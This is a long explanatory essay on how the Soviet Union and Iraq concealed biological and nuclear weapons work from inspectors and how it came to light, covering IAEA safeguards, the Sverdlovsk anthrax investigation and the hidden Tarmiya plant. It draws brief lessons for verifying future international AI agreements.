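# How states have concealed weapons programs from arms inspectors, and what this teaches about verifying AI agreements

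## How arms inspection works and what a state can hide from it

In arms inspection, outsiders check whether a state is keeping a promise not to build or hold certain weapons. The promise is usually made in a treaty, though the UN Security Council imposed Iraq's after the 1991 Gulf War. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites and materials around the world. The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) inspected Iraq's biological, chemical and missile programs from 1991 to 1998. States have hidden weapons work from both bodies, and the Soviet Union hid a very large program while it belonged to a treaty that provided for no inspectors.

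The Soviet Union, Iraq, Syria and Iran left a record detailed enough to show how they hid weapons programs and how others found out. That record is also relevant to artificial intelligence (AI), because researchers have proposed international limits on it, and a government that accepted such limits would want to know whether the others were complying.

### The usual sequence

Inspection begins with a declaration, in which a state tells inspectors about its relevant sites, materials, equipment and activities. Nuclear safeguards, the IAEA's system of checks, are a highly developed example. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022), a state must report all its nuclear material within 30 days of the end of the month in which its safeguards agreement takes effect. The agency uses this first report to create a national inventory, which it updates as the state reports imports, exports,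 production and losses.

Inspectors then check the declaration through routine inspections. They compare a plant's records with the state's reports, count and weigh containers, take samples, and check the seals and cameras that the agency has installed. They normally give a week's notice, or 24 hours where a plant handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and they may make some visits unannounced. On a routine inspection they have access only to the plant's records and to agreed "strategic points" within it. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a piece for Uppsala University by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, puts the agency's workload at about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities.

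When inspectors find a mismatch, they ask the state to explain it. The cause may be innocent, such as an accounting mistake. If the explanation is not satisfactory, the agency may treat the matter as a possible anomaly. That category also covers tampering with the agency's equipment, unreported changes to a plant and refusal of access.

The last step is a request to enter a place that the state never declared. The IAEA can ask for a "special inspection" when it judges that the state's information is not enough for it to do its job. It has to consult the state first, and inspectors can enter only if the state lets them in.

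North Korea went through the whole sequence in 1993. The agency's checks had found inconsistencies with the country's first report, and satellite images from a member state pointed to two undeclared sites. Inspectors wanted to sample the waste there, which could show whether North Korea had separated plutonium without declaring it. In February the agency's board called access "essential and urgent", but North Korea did not grant it. On 1 April the board found that the agency could not verify the country's compliance and reported the case to the Security Council.

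### Correctness and completeness

Inspectors have to establish whether a state's declaration is correct, meaning that everything in it is true, and complete, meaning that it leaves nothing out.

Suppose a state declares a single uranium plant that holds 100 drums, each with 20 kg of uranium. During the year, the plant receives ten drums and ships ten. Inspectors count 100 drums, weigh a random selection, and find that everything matches the state's records. Meanwhile, an undeclared second plant 200 km away enriches uranium from a domestic mine. The declaration is correct but incomplete, so the state passes every inspection of its declared sites while cheating.

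Weighing more drums would not help, and the IAEA's own arithmetic makes this plain. To decide how many items to check, the agency uses the formula

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

where N is the number of items, D is the number that a cheat would have to empty to get the quantity he wants, and β is the chance of missing all of them that the agency will accept. If the state has emptied 5 of the 100 drums and the agency accepts a 10% chance of missing them, n comes to 100 × (1 − 0.1^(1/5)), or 37 drums. So 37 weighings give about a 90% chance of catching at least one empty drum, provided the scales never err. No such calculation exists for the second plant. Nobody has a list of undeclared plants to sample from, and weighing all 100 drums leaves the chance of finding it exactly where it was.

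The mine makes matters worse. Under the standard nuclear agreement, full accounting starts only when uranium is pure enough for enrichment or for making fuel. A secret plant that lives on domestic ore therefore takes nothing from the inspected stock, and no inspector will ever find a drum missing. (The Additional Protocol, a later supplement to the standard agreement, obliges the states that accept it to report their mines.)

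For about twenty years, the IAEA concentrated in practice on declared material at declared plants. The discovery of Iraq's secret program in 1991 discredited that approach. But inspectors with a right to look for undeclared work still need to know where to look. Hans Blix, then the agency's director general, told its board in December 1991 that no inspectorate could search a whole country blind, and that the agency would have to take information from outside, including from national intelligence services. The IAEA has also conceded in its bulletin that it needs a high level of cooperation from a state to check effectively whether the state has declared everything. States with secret plants have the least reason to cooperate.

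### A site, a purpose or the accounts

A state can hide a site, the purpose of a site that inspectors already know about, or the quantities and history in its accounts. The IAEA has a formal aim that corresponds to each. It tries to detect undeclared material and activities anywhere in the country, undeclared production at declared plants, and the removal of declared material.

An undeclared site is a place where a state does relevant work that it hasn't disclosed to inspectors. Syria built a reactor at al-Kibar, and Iran began an enrichment plant at Fordow, without reporting them to the IAEA. Inspectors may still find such a site through a signature, which is an observable trace such as heat, a power line, a guarded fence or a chemical residue. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) points out that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because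 they are rare and emit radiation.

Governments look for signatures with their own satellites, sensors and signals interception, which diplomats call national technical means. They can use these without the consent of the states they are checking on. The IAEA, which has no spies, buys commercial satellite images, reads the scientific literature and, as Baker describes, receives voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies. A government can withhold such a tip or pass one on for reasons of its own. Some treaties protect the use of national technical means. In a dataset of 33 arms control treaties, Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten clauses against interfering with them and seven that prohibit concealment, all in two-party treaties.

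The Soviet Union hid the purpose of its biological weapons work behind Biopreparat, an organization whose public business was civilian pharmaceuticals. Such a front is a cover activity, meaning real or pretended civilian work that explains why a weapons site exists. Cover is most convincing where equipment is dual-use, meaning usable for both permitted and prohibited purposes, because an inspector learns little from finding it. The IAEA's glossary gives a nuclear example in which the operator of an inspected reactor adds undeclared pieces of uranium, lets the reactor turn some of that uranium into plutonium, and then removes the pieces, all without changing the building or its official function.

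To detect such concealment, nuclear inspectors use environmental sampling. They swab surfaces or take soil to find microscopic particles left by past work. Laboratories can analyse single particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across, and one swab can reveal several materials or activities. If the results do not fit what the state declared for that building, the agency questions the state.

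Iraq, in its dealings with UNSCOM, is the main example of false accounts. The standard check on accounts is a material balance, a comparison of what a state made or imported with what it used, destroyed or still has. In the IAEA's notation,

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the stock at the start of the period, X is everything added, Y is everything removed, and PE is the stock physically there at the end. MUF, or "material unaccounted for", is the difference between the expected final stock, PB + X − Y, and PE. In the invented plant above, MUF is (2,000 + 200 − 200) − 2,000 = 0 kg.

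When inspectors can count items, such as sealed drums, any discrepancy means a problem. Powders and liquids are harder to account for because every measurement carries some error. For a plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel, the agency expects an uncertainty of about 1% when it closes the balance, or 10 kg if 1,000 kg of plutonium went through the plant. The statistical tests usually raise an alarm at two or three times the uncertainty, so a loss of 20 kg, enough for more than one bomb, could be mistaken for measurement error.

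A state that wants to take material from its own declared stock can try to keep the amount within this margin. It can also falsify the records, replace real fuel with dummies, or borrow material from another plant during the inspection, which is why inspectors sometimes visit two plants at once. Y is the easiest term to abuse because it includes waste and losses, which leave little behind to weigh. Unless inspectors verify those entries, an operator can use them to set the gap at any value it likes. UNSCOM had a similar problem with Iraqi weapons that no longer existed. The gap can also suggest concealment where there is none, because missing paperwork can produce the same number as a hidden stockpile.

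### What inspectors had the right to do

Inspectors can do only as much of this as their governing text allows. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no verification measures. *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?* (Revill, Borrie and Lennane, 2022) describes the attempt to add some. An expert group had evaluated 21 possible measures by 1993. Negotiators then met for 24 sessions between 1995 and 2001, and the last version of their working draft still had more than 1,000 pairs of square brackets around disputed wording. In 2001 the United States rejected a compromise text as ineffective, and the talks collapsed. The US government was also worried about its biodefence secrets, and US drug companies were worried about their commercial secrets.

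Iraq was at the other extreme, a defeated state with little say in the terms. The UN Security Council provided for the inspection commission UNSCOM in *Resolution 687* of 3 April 1991. *On-Site Inspection Measures and Interviews*, a paper on those inspections, explains that UNSCOM was to inspect on the basis of Iraq's declarations and at any other location it chose. Later that year the Council confirmed UNSCOM's right to choose extra sites for inspection and overflight. After Iraq shut inspectors out of some of these sites, the Council demanded "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access" in *Resolution 1060* of 1996. Even so, the UN agreed to special procedures for eight presidential sites in a 1998 memorandum, which the Congressional Research Service lists in *Iraq-Kuwait*.

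| | Who inspects | Access to declared sites | Access to undeclared sites | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Nobody; the treaty had a three-person support unit in 2022 | None | None; a state can seek consultations or complain to the Security Council | Revill and colleagues |
| Nuclear safeguards, standard agreement | IAEA | Agreed strategic points and records on routine visits | Special inspection, after consultation with the state | IAEA |
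| UN resolutions on Iraq | UNSCOM; IAEA for nuclear matters | Unrestricted, including equipment and records | Unrestricted, at any site the inspectors chose | UN Security Council |

The right to enter any site solves only part of the completeness problem. UNSCOM had that right in Iraq, but it still had to decide which sites to inspect.

### The equivalents in AI

An agreement on AI would give inspectors different things to look for. Developers train and run large AI systems on specialized chips called accelerators, which they install by the thousand in data centers, buildings that provide power and cooling. These chips are dual-use. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the same cluster of chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons, whereas the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use. The work may also need few people, because AI research agents are systems that can carry out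 research steps, such as writing code and running experiments, with little human input. A state could use them to do prohibited research in a data center it has declared. Attested logs might help inspectors. These are records of computing activity signed by the hardware that produced them, so that inspectors can detect later changes. No international body exists to inspect any of this. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who wrote after a research workshop in April 2026, discuss an AI inspectorate as something a future treaty would have to create.

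### The missing cases

The record of past concealment is skewed because it leaves out programs that stayed secret. Baker reports that the strongest verification system for each type of nuclear treaty has had no known major failure. Weaker nuclear safeguards repeatedly missed undeclared plants, although each program came to light or was abandoned before it produced a weapon. These findings are encouraging, but they cover only known cases, and Baker counts only a few known attempts at serious violation under the stronger systems.

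Four exposed states is the expected result whether four states cheated and all were caught, or twenty cheated and one in five was caught. Studying the four in more detail cannot show which is true, because nobody knows how many states cheated. The sample probably also gives a distorted picture of methods, because it includes only concealment that eventually failed and overrepresents means of discovery that governments were willing to make public. An intelligence service that finds a site through an intercepted call, for example, has good reason to keep the interception secret.

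The cases can still show that a tactic worked for a certain time, or that a certain kind of clue was once enough to expose a site, but they cannot provide a success rate for either side. Whether concealment is discovered can depend on luck. Romania's communist government reprocessed a small amount of plutonium in 1985 without declaring the work, and the IAEA learned of it only because the next government volunteered the information.

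## The Soviet biological weapons program behind Biopreparat, 1972–1992

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The year before, its leaders had issued a secret decree starting a new program to develop them. Davis writes in *Nuclear Blindness* (1999) that the Soviets did not believe the United States would be foolish enough to give up its own biological weapons, and regarded the treaty as worthless.

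The people who ran the program had no treaty inspectors to fear, but they did have to worry about satellites, spies, foreign scientists and their own staff. Smithson's *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (2025) describes in detail how they dealt with these threats. She visited 16 of the program's sites and interviewed more than a hundred of its scientists.

### A civilian agency with military money

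In 1973 the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, an association of research institutes and factories that was officially part of the medical industry. Many of its sites did make veterinary and pharmaceutical products, which they sold at home and abroad. Davis estimates that civilian work never made up much more than 15% of the activity at any of Biopreparat's 52 sites, some of which were only workshops and garages. Even a small civilian output justified a factory's existence and its fermenters, the tanks in which both drug companies and weapons programs grow microbes.

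The Ministry of Defence funded Biopreparat, and the ministry's 15th Directorate supplied most of the staff, supervised the work, and coordinated it with about a dozen military institutes. A general ran Biopreparat. The Ministry of Trade covertly bought equipment and animals, the KGB obtained exotic strains of pathogens, and the Ministry of Justice kept special judges and lawyers for legal matters involving the program, which officials called "special problems".

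According to Davis, before Biopreparat the ministry had done its weapons work only in its own establishments, where a foreign analyst would look first. As a civilian association, Biopreparat could also recruit through the Academy of Sciences and the Ministry of Health, so it could choose from a generation of biologists who in other countries would have gone into universities or drug companies.

Smithson puts the number of people in the whole program at about 65,000. Of these, roughly 30,000 worked for Biopreparat, 15,000 for the 15th Directorate, and 10,000 for the Ministry of Agriculture, on weapons against crops and livestock. Davis estimates at least 50,000 for what he calls "the whole system", plus another 15,000 in Ministry of Defence facilities. The totals match, and so do the parts if Davis's 50,000 covers the agricultural, health and academic institutes as well as Biopreparat, although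 he doesn't say so.

The agreement between Smithson's and Davis's figures is weaker evidence than it appears, because both could come from the same few insiders. Smithson's sources include the memoir of a defector, Ken Alibek, and Davis gives no source. The number of sites is even less certain. Smithson puts the total at 40 to 50, but the sites she attributes to each ministry add up to about 75.

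### What the staff knew

Many of the scientists lived in remote closed cities that Soviet maps did not show. But one institute was in Leningrad, and an important military one was in Sverdlovsk, a city of more than a million people. In these large cities, secrecy depended much more on limiting what the staff knew and whom they could tell.

Smithson describes four levels of access. Most recruits began at the first, with what they took for an ordinary research job, such as studying how a bacterium causes disease. Their managers told them not to talk to scientists in neighbouring laboratories, which they found odd, and they noticed unusual security at nearby buildings. At the second level, scientists learned that they were part of a secret weapons program, but the official line was that their research would serve only to defend the country against an aggressive American one. At the third, they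 learned that the work was offensive and got an overview of some of the weapons. At the fourth, they learned the details of specific weapons projects and some of the connections between them. They signed a secrecy pledge at every level.

The second level was therefore a cover story for people already in on the secret. It was useful because the Convention allows defensive research, so a scientist who believed the story could think of his work as lawful. It did not reassure everyone, and Smithson mentions one scientist who vomited within minutes of learning what the second level involved.

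Few people knew the full scope of the work even in their own institute, so a junior scientist who talked could have exposed a laboratory or a project, but probably not the whole program. Only someone near the top could have done that. People at that level received good pay, access to shops closed to other citizens, and holidays in special resorts. Many objected in private to what they did, but believed they could not resign without extreme consequences. The KGB spied on them constantly, only a trusted handful could travel abroad, and no Soviet newspaper could have printed their story. Tens of thousands of people worked in the program, but no senior member defected until 1989, sixteen years after Biopreparat's creation.

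### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

The program's worst known failure of secrecy was an accident in Sverdlovsk, 1,400 km east of Moscow, where more than sixty people died of anthrax in April and May 1979. The city had a military microbiology institute inside a base called Compound 19. Anthrax is a bacterial disease of grazing animals that people can catch through the skin, by eating infected meat or, rarely, by breathing in the spores.

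Reports reached the Western press early in 1980. Later that year Soviet medical, veterinary and legal journals published the official explanation that anthrax had broken out among livestock south of the city and that people had caught it by eating contaminated meat or touching sick animals.

The cover story was a good one because much of it was true. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) confirm in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* that anthrax had been present among the region's animals since before the 1917 revolution, and that sheep and cattle died of it in April 1979. The authorities put up posters about uninspected meat, which they confiscated at highway checkpoints and burned. In 1988 two Soviet doctors who had dealt with the outbreak presented the case to American specialists. They reported 96 patients, 79 with intestinal anthrax and 17 with the skin form, and therefore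 no inhalation cases. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, and three of his later co-authors attended these meetings and found the account plausible but thought it needed more evidence.

By then the US Defense Intelligence Agency had had a different account for eight years. According to Smithson's summary, the agency's March 1980 assessment drew on four Soviet informants. The most important was a physician who had spoken to doctors treating the victims. The symptoms he or she described did not fit infection through food or skin. The informants also reported a loud bang at the military complex, and said that seven or eight army reservists who had been inside it died of anthrax of the lungs four days later. They said the meat story appeared only after ten days, when a district epidemiologist passed it on to local hospitals.

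The informants were right about the central point but wrong, or at least unreliable, about much else. Meselson and colleagues later found five reservists among the dead, the first of whom died nine days after the release. In 1986 the agency published an estimate that an explosion had released 10 kg of dry anthrax. Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system. Meselson and colleagues calculated that the airborne spores could have weighed between a few milligrams and nearly a gram, while Smithson puts the leak at about 100 grams. Much of the difference between these estimates comes from uncertainty about how many spores it takes to kill a person, but 10 kg is at least ten thousand times what Meselson and colleagues calculated from the pattern of deaths.

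### Mapping the victims against the wind

Meselson's team reached the city in June 1992, thirteen years after the event, and went back in August 1993. The KGB had confiscated hospital and public health records, so the team began with a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had compiled from KGB files to compensate the families.

Because of the list's source, the team checked it against other evidence. They found 61 of its names on gravestones in the part of a cemetery that the city had set aside for anthrax victims. They obtained notes on 42 autopsies from local pathologists, and everyone autopsied was on the list except one unidentified man. They then visited homes and interviewed relatives and friends of 43 of the dead, along with nine survivors or their families. They dropped three doubtful cases and added the unidentified man and 11 survivors, for a total of 77 patients.

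Investigators knew where 66 of the 77 patients lived and worked. Most lived and worked in the south of the city, but nine neither lived nor worked there. Five of those nine had attended reserve classes at Compound 32, an army base next to Compound 19. The classes began on Monday 2 April, and the men went home every evening, so if they caught the disease there, it was during the day that week.

So the team mapped where each of the 66 had probably been during the day that week. Fifty-seven of these places were in a narrow strip about 4 km long, which ran from the military institute to the southern edge of the city. Three of the other people lived in the strip. Of the remaining six, three (a truck driver, a pipe layer and a telephone worker) had jobs that could have taken them there. Beyond the city, the six villages where livestock had died lay along the same line, the farthest 50 km away.

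The last step was to check the wind readings, which the city's airport had taken every three hours and an American archive had kept. Between the reservists' first class and the first known human case on 4 April, the wind blew along the line of victims only on Monday 2 April, from four in the morning until seven in the evening. During the rest of April, it blew that way in fewer than 2% of readings.

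Bad meat could have killed both people and animals, but it could not easily explain why the victims' workplaces lay along the path of Monday's wind. The autopsies independently supported the same conclusion, since the Russian pathologists who performed them found that the victims had inhaled the disease.

One objection in the Russian press was that a leak from Compound 19 should have caused far more cases close to the base than farther away. The team replied that a cloud widens as it drifts. In their model, the dose along the cloud's centre fell by a factor of 40 between 0.3 and 3 km from the source, but the dose summed across its full width fell only by a factor of 4. The team also lacked the exact positions of people inside the two compounds, and could not explain why nobody under 24 had caught the inhaled form.

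The map showed where the spores came from, but it did not prove a breach of the Convention. Officials at the institute said they had been developing a better vaccine, which the Convention permits, and according to the paper, it was still not known what work was done at the compound. Outsiders had to rely on people who had worked in the program for evidence of that.

### Why governments discounted the warnings

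By the mid-1980s Britain and the United States had a catalogue of intelligence about the Soviet program that Kelly (2002) describes as impressive in *Verification Yearbook 2002*. American analysts in that decade identified at least seven military sites and the secret council that supervised the work. They also inferred from Soviet scientific publications that biologists were trying to engineer more dangerous microbes. In 1984 the US government formally accused the Soviet Union of maintaining an offensive program. Koblentz (2009) considers American intelligence on the program better than people commonly think.

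But few senior officials acted on it. Davis blames what he calls "nuclear blindness", the belief that only a weapon's explosive power matters. A country with thousands of nuclear warheads seemed to have no use for biological weapons. The United States had renounced them in 1969, partly because of a CIA estimate that the Soviet military was also sceptical of them, and afterwards many people mistakenly concluded that they did not work. Governments then moved or retired their specialists and closed the intelligence desks that covered the subject. In 1979, the year of the Sverdlovsk outbreak, a senior British official described the biological threat as nebulous.

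Analysts also looked for a program that resembled the ones they knew. Vozrozhdeniye Island, in the Aral Sea, was the main Soviet open-air test site for biological weapons. German wartime files had pointed to it, and aerial images in 1957 showed a guarded military facility. Yet a 1965 American report did not label it a biological test site. According to Smithson, its reasons were that the visible test grids were small and ill-defined, unlike those at American proving grounds, that the airstrip was too simple, and that people lived on an island three miles away. The analysts assumed, in effect, that the Soviet military would build as the Americans did and take similar care to protect people nearby. The island was still only a "candidate" site in 1986.

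The sceptics also had reasons for doubt. Doug MacEachin, the CIA's head of arms control, complained that the estimates of the 1980s "went beyond the evidence too many times". The claim of 10 kg of anthrax at Sverdlovsk suggests that he was right about some of them. A policy maker who caught such an exaggeration had a reason to discount the next report, even if it was true. Satellites could not settle the argument. At Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, one of the largest production plants, the bunkers were recognizable from above, but nobody could tell from the outside what the other buildings contained.

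### Pasechnik and Alibek

Vladimir Pasechnik, director of the Institute of Ultrapure Preparations, Biopreparat's site in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. His first-hand account of the nature and scale of the work contradicted the assumption that a nuclear power would not bother with biological weapons. Kelly writes that Pasechnik's defection made the intelligence credible enough to get the attention of leaders in London and Washington. Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher and President George H. W. Bush then confronted the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, directly. Pasechnik also knew individual institutes and what went on in them, so he could tell the British and Americans where to look.

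Alibek left for the United States in 1992. Unlike Pasechnik, who had run one institute, he had been entitled to information about the entire program. He told the CIA about its research, its capacity to produce weapons in wartime, and the military's plans for using them.

Alibek's first debriefers did not believe the most important parts of his account. Smithson, drawing on his memoir, reports that they cared more about counting weapons than about the advanced agents he described. A senior US Army scientist dismissed his account of engineered pathogens as "sheer fantasy". The Americans could not see why anyone would want to make a deadly microbe deadlier, and began to accept the account only after a veteran of the old American weapons program joined the sessions. US intelligence officials did not debrief Serguei Popov, another scientist from the Soviet program, until eight years after he arrived,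 and even then they hardly asked about his own research.

Scepticism about Alibek's production figures is better supported. The CIA and the Department of Defense concluded that he had exaggerated the quantities that the Soviet Union made, or could have made, in a year. American visits later showed how large the Stepnogorsk plant was. One building held ten fermenters, each four storeys high, and Smithson gives the plant's capacity as 300 metric tons of anthrax in ten months. That capacity supports Alibek's claims about what the country could have produced, but it is much weaker evidence for his claims about what it did produce. Plants such as Stepnogorsk existed largely to start production at short notice in a war, and their fermenters may have stood idle most of the time.

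Alibek's reliability matters for more than the tonnage, because he is also a source on Biopreparat's structure, staff numbers and internal secrecy. Other witnesses agree with him on several of these points, and the Russian government agreed that the program existed. The precise figures deserve more caution.

### How the Soviet side prepared for visitors

In 1990, under pressure from London and Washington, Gorbachev invited British and American experts to visit Biopreparat sites. Before the visits, the governments had to negotiate which institutes the experts would see, how long they would stay, what counted as part of a site, which parts they could enter, and what they could record. Kelly notes that these long talks gave the Soviet authorities time to clean up and to prepare a cover story, or "legenda", for each institute.

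According to Smithson, the Politburo approved a plan to show visitors only sites that staff had already scrubbed, and Gorbachev stipulated in a separate document that weapons work should resume after the visitors left. Staff memorized cover stories and hid whatever evidence they could move.

The team visited four institutes in January 1991 that Pasechnik had known well. At Obolensk, south of Moscow, their hosts cited quarantine rules to keep them out of the plague laboratories and some chambers for testing aerosols (fine airborne mists of microbes). Officials also resisted a close look at a chamber for testing explosive release. At Koltsovo, in Siberia, technical staff admitted that they worked on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them in front of the visitors. At Pasechnik's old institute, the hosts said that the test chambers were for agricultural projects and that some enclosed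 milling machines were salt grinders.

The visitors could not do much to test these answers on the spot because they had little time, could not work with documents, and had to argue over every sample. But they still learned something from seeing a chamber that staff could neither remove nor explain.

### Buildings that did not fit their purpose

The teams made further visits in 1993 and 1994, to Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk, and again to Obolensk. At the first three, they found features that didn't fit the sites' supposed civilian work. The sites had excessive containment, meaning the airlocks, filters and low air pressure that keep dangerous microbes from escaping. Containment is expensive, so a factory has little reason to install much more than its products require. The sites also had aerosol test chambers and space for lines that would fill weapons. Large-scale production took place in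 hardened buildings, although a maker of medicines has no obvious need to survive an attack.

A test chamber or an airlock proves little by itself, because a country may lawfully study how to protect people against germ attack. These features mattered when they didn't match the host's account of the site. A test chamber would have been easier to explain at an institute that had presented itself as a defence laboratory than at one that claimed to do agricultural research. The cover activity had protected Biopreparat from satellites for years, but it also gave visitors a specific claim to check against what they saw.

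The age of the equipment also mattered. When a Soviet team toured four American sites in December 1991, it saw old storage bunkers, derelict filling lines and half-dismantled test chambers, and accused the United States of keeping a program in reserve. The accusation was self-serving, but the remains were real, most of them left over from the program that President Nixon had ended in 1969, before the Convention existed. The evidence at Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk, by contrast, indicated activity after 1975, when the Convention was in force.

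### What exposure achieved

In January 1992, soon after the Soviet Union collapsed, Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted that the country had violated the Convention. He promised to close the program and severely cut its budget. Military leaders had asked Alibek and others for reports that would help persuade him to keep the program and continue hiding it. In May a newspaper quoted Yeltsin as saying of the 1979 Sverdlovsk outbreak that "the KGB admitted that our military developments were the cause". He had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk that year. In September a deputy foreign minister said that the offensive program had run from 1946 until March 1992.

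That same month Russia, Britain and the United States issued a joint statement known as the Trilateral Agreement. Russia agreed to accept visits to any non-military biological site at any time, as long as commercial secrets were protected. The 1993 and 1994 visits under this agreement required, in principle, only 24 hours' notice, which left far less time to remove evidence from a site than the 1990 talks had.

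The Russian side then used the definition of a site to limit access. Each round allowed visits to four sites, and Berdsk and Omutninsk shared their grounds with other organizations that the visitors also suspected. Negotiators defined a site by its legal boundary, not its physical one, so the teams could not fully explore the neighboring buildings without giving up another visit. An inquiry Yeltsin had ordered into Pasechnik's institute went no better. The Russian commissioners mostly watched the British and American observers ask the questions, then concluded that nothing improper was going on there at present.

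The visits had to be reciprocal, so Russia chose to inspect two sites in the United States owned by the drug company Pfizer. Pfizer was so worried about its trade secrets that Vice-President Al Gore had to intervene before it would admit the inspectors. Kelly says this episode is one reason for the American drug industry's lasting hostility to biological inspections.

The Trilateral Agreement failed over access to military sites. Britain and the United States wanted to see the Ministry of Defence's own institutes, including the one in Sverdlovsk, and Russia refused. Russia also gave no full account of its past program, although the other two governments had presented confidential accounts of theirs. Kelly concludes that the agreement "failed dramatically". Smithson adds that Britain and the United States never applied enough political or economic pressure to force Russia to close the program.

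Exposure therefore gave outsiders access to much of the civilian half of the program, but not to the military half. An American aid program for dismantling Soviet weapons demolished the plant at Stepnogorsk and helped convert other sites to peaceful work. Russia claimed in its 1992 declaration to the Convention's other members that the Soviet program had never achieved anything of military significance, and Russian diplomats went back to blaming contaminated meat for the deaths in Sverdlovsk. Smithson writes that no outsider has ever had access to the core military facilities.

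Smithson reports that in 2020 the US State Department repeated its concern that Russia maintained an offensive biological weapons program and had never documented the full destruction or conversion of the Soviet one. In its report on arms control compliance, the State Department (2025) found that Russia was "extensively modernizing" the sites it had inherited, including the military institute at Sergiev Posad, near Moscow, where Soviet scientists had worked on smallpox and Ebola. New laboratories there would suit defensive research as well as weapons work, and foreign governments have to judge between the two without entering the sites, much as they did in the 1980s.

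## Iraq's undeclared uranium enrichment and its exposure in 1991

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1969, promising not to build nuclear weapons and accepting IAEA safeguards. Inspectors visited its nuclear scientists twice a year, whereas Biopreparat never had to admit any treaty inspectors. Iraq still began its secret enrichment program at Tuwaitha, the research centre near Baghdad that those inspectors visited.

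Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, usually to about 90% for a bomb. Iraq took up enrichment after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor at Tuwaitha in June 1981. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reports in *Deception Activities* that the physicist Jaffar Dhia Jaffar persuaded Saddam Hussein four months later that Iraq could stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and run a secret weapons program without serious difficulty. Jaffar instead told inspectors that the purpose of enrichment was to train people and build up useful industry. Two of those inspectors, Davis and Kay (1992), estimate in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that the program came to employ 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers.

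### Why the regular inspections missed it

The IAEA's job was to account for the nuclear material Iraq had declared. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) reports that this material was in two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store, which together took up little more than a quarter of the Tuwaitha site. In other buildings there, Iraqi engineers built and tested several generations of enrichment machines. The agency could have requested a special inspection of those buildings, but it had never requested one anywhere. Davis and Kay found no record of a government urging one in Iraq or supplying evidence for it.

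Inspectors could not have found the program by checking Iraq's uranium accounts either, because the engineers could draw on nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that Iraq had never reported. Some of it came from Brazil, Niger and Portugal, and some was extracted from Iraq's own phosphate ore.

Iraq also cheated inside the inspected part of the site. Its scientists loaded uranium into a fuel bundle meant only for display, irradiated it in the Soviet-built reactor, and extracted about 3 grams of plutonium. They got a similar amount from spent fuel that the IAEA had agreed to exempt from its checks. These amounts had little military value, because a bomb needs kilograms. But the inspectors missed the evasion at a reactor they visited regularly, so their narrow mandate explains most, but not all, of the failure.

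### The hidden plant at Tarmiya

Iraq tried several enrichment methods and made the most progress with electromagnetic separation. A separator, or calutron, sends a beam of charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends their path. The radius of the curve grows with the square root of an atom's mass, so it is about 0.6% larger for uranium-238 than for uranium-235. If the radius is one metre, the two beams are about 13 mm apart after half a turn, where separate pockets catch them. Each machine produces little, so a plant needs many very large magnets and a lot of electricity.

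The United States used this method in the Manhattan Project, its wartime bomb program, and then dropped it for more economical ones. Few analysts expected anyone to revive it. Davis and Kay call this a major error by intelligence agencies, the IAEA and independent experts.

The main plant was at Tarmiya, on the Tigris north of Baghdad. Its largest building had room for 70 separators, which at full performance could have made 15 to 30 kg of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs. A Yugoslav firm built the complex to Iraqi specifications, and Iraq then used the plans for a duplicate at Ash Sharqat, in the north.

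Photo-interpreters treat guards and fences as signs that a building matters. Iraq put the Tarmiya plant inside a large military exclusion zone, which kept strangers away, so the plant had no security fence or air defences of its own to draw attention to it.

Iraq supplied power to Tarmiya through a buried 30-kV cable. Overhead lines would have been a sign of heavy electricity use, which researchers also propose to look for in hidden data centers. Tucker (1996), in *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment*, and FAS trace the cable to a 150-MW substation several kilometers away. Davis and Kay, who inspected the plant, describe a 175-MW substation on the site, fed by the cable from a larger substation several kilometers away. If Davis and Kay are right, the power supply was less well hidden, because a satellite could have photographed the substation on the site.

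Uranium dust escaping from the plant would have been a third signature, detectable by instruments downwind. Tarmiya had a costly unit for washing uranium out of used separator parts, and FAS reports that the unit's air passed through three sets of filters. The plant never reached full production, so nobody knows how well the filters would have worked.

Buying the magnets could also have exposed the program, since each needed iron pole pieces 4.5 metres across. The supplier or an export official could have recognized the shape of finished pieces. Iraq's State Electric Establishment instead ordered crude castings from a European foundry, and Iraqi factories machined them to size. An electricity company was a believable buyer of heavy iron parts, and export controls did not cover the program's other materials and electronics.

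Tucker adds that Iraqi engineers studied foreign enrichment plants so they could leave out features an analyst would recognize. They also knew roughly what American satellites could see, because the United States had shared satellite images with Iraq during its war with Iran. Tucker treats the choice of an old-fashioned method as part of the deception. Davis and Kay explain it more practically, saying that Iraq had cheap hydroelectric power and believed it already had the necessary skills. But concealment did affect the choice, since Iraqi officials told inspectors they had rejected another process, gaseous diffusion, partly because the purchases would attract attention.

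This concealment did more to hide the plant's purpose than its existence. During the Gulf War, the Americans suspected that Tarmiya made centrifuges (another type of enrichment machine) or missiles. An aircraft diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at the largest building, and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people hurrying to remove equipment. This convinced the Americans that the building was important, and heavy air raids destroyed both Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat. Eight separators had been running at Tarmiya, and by Iraq's account they had produced about 600 grams of uranium with an average enrichment of 4%.

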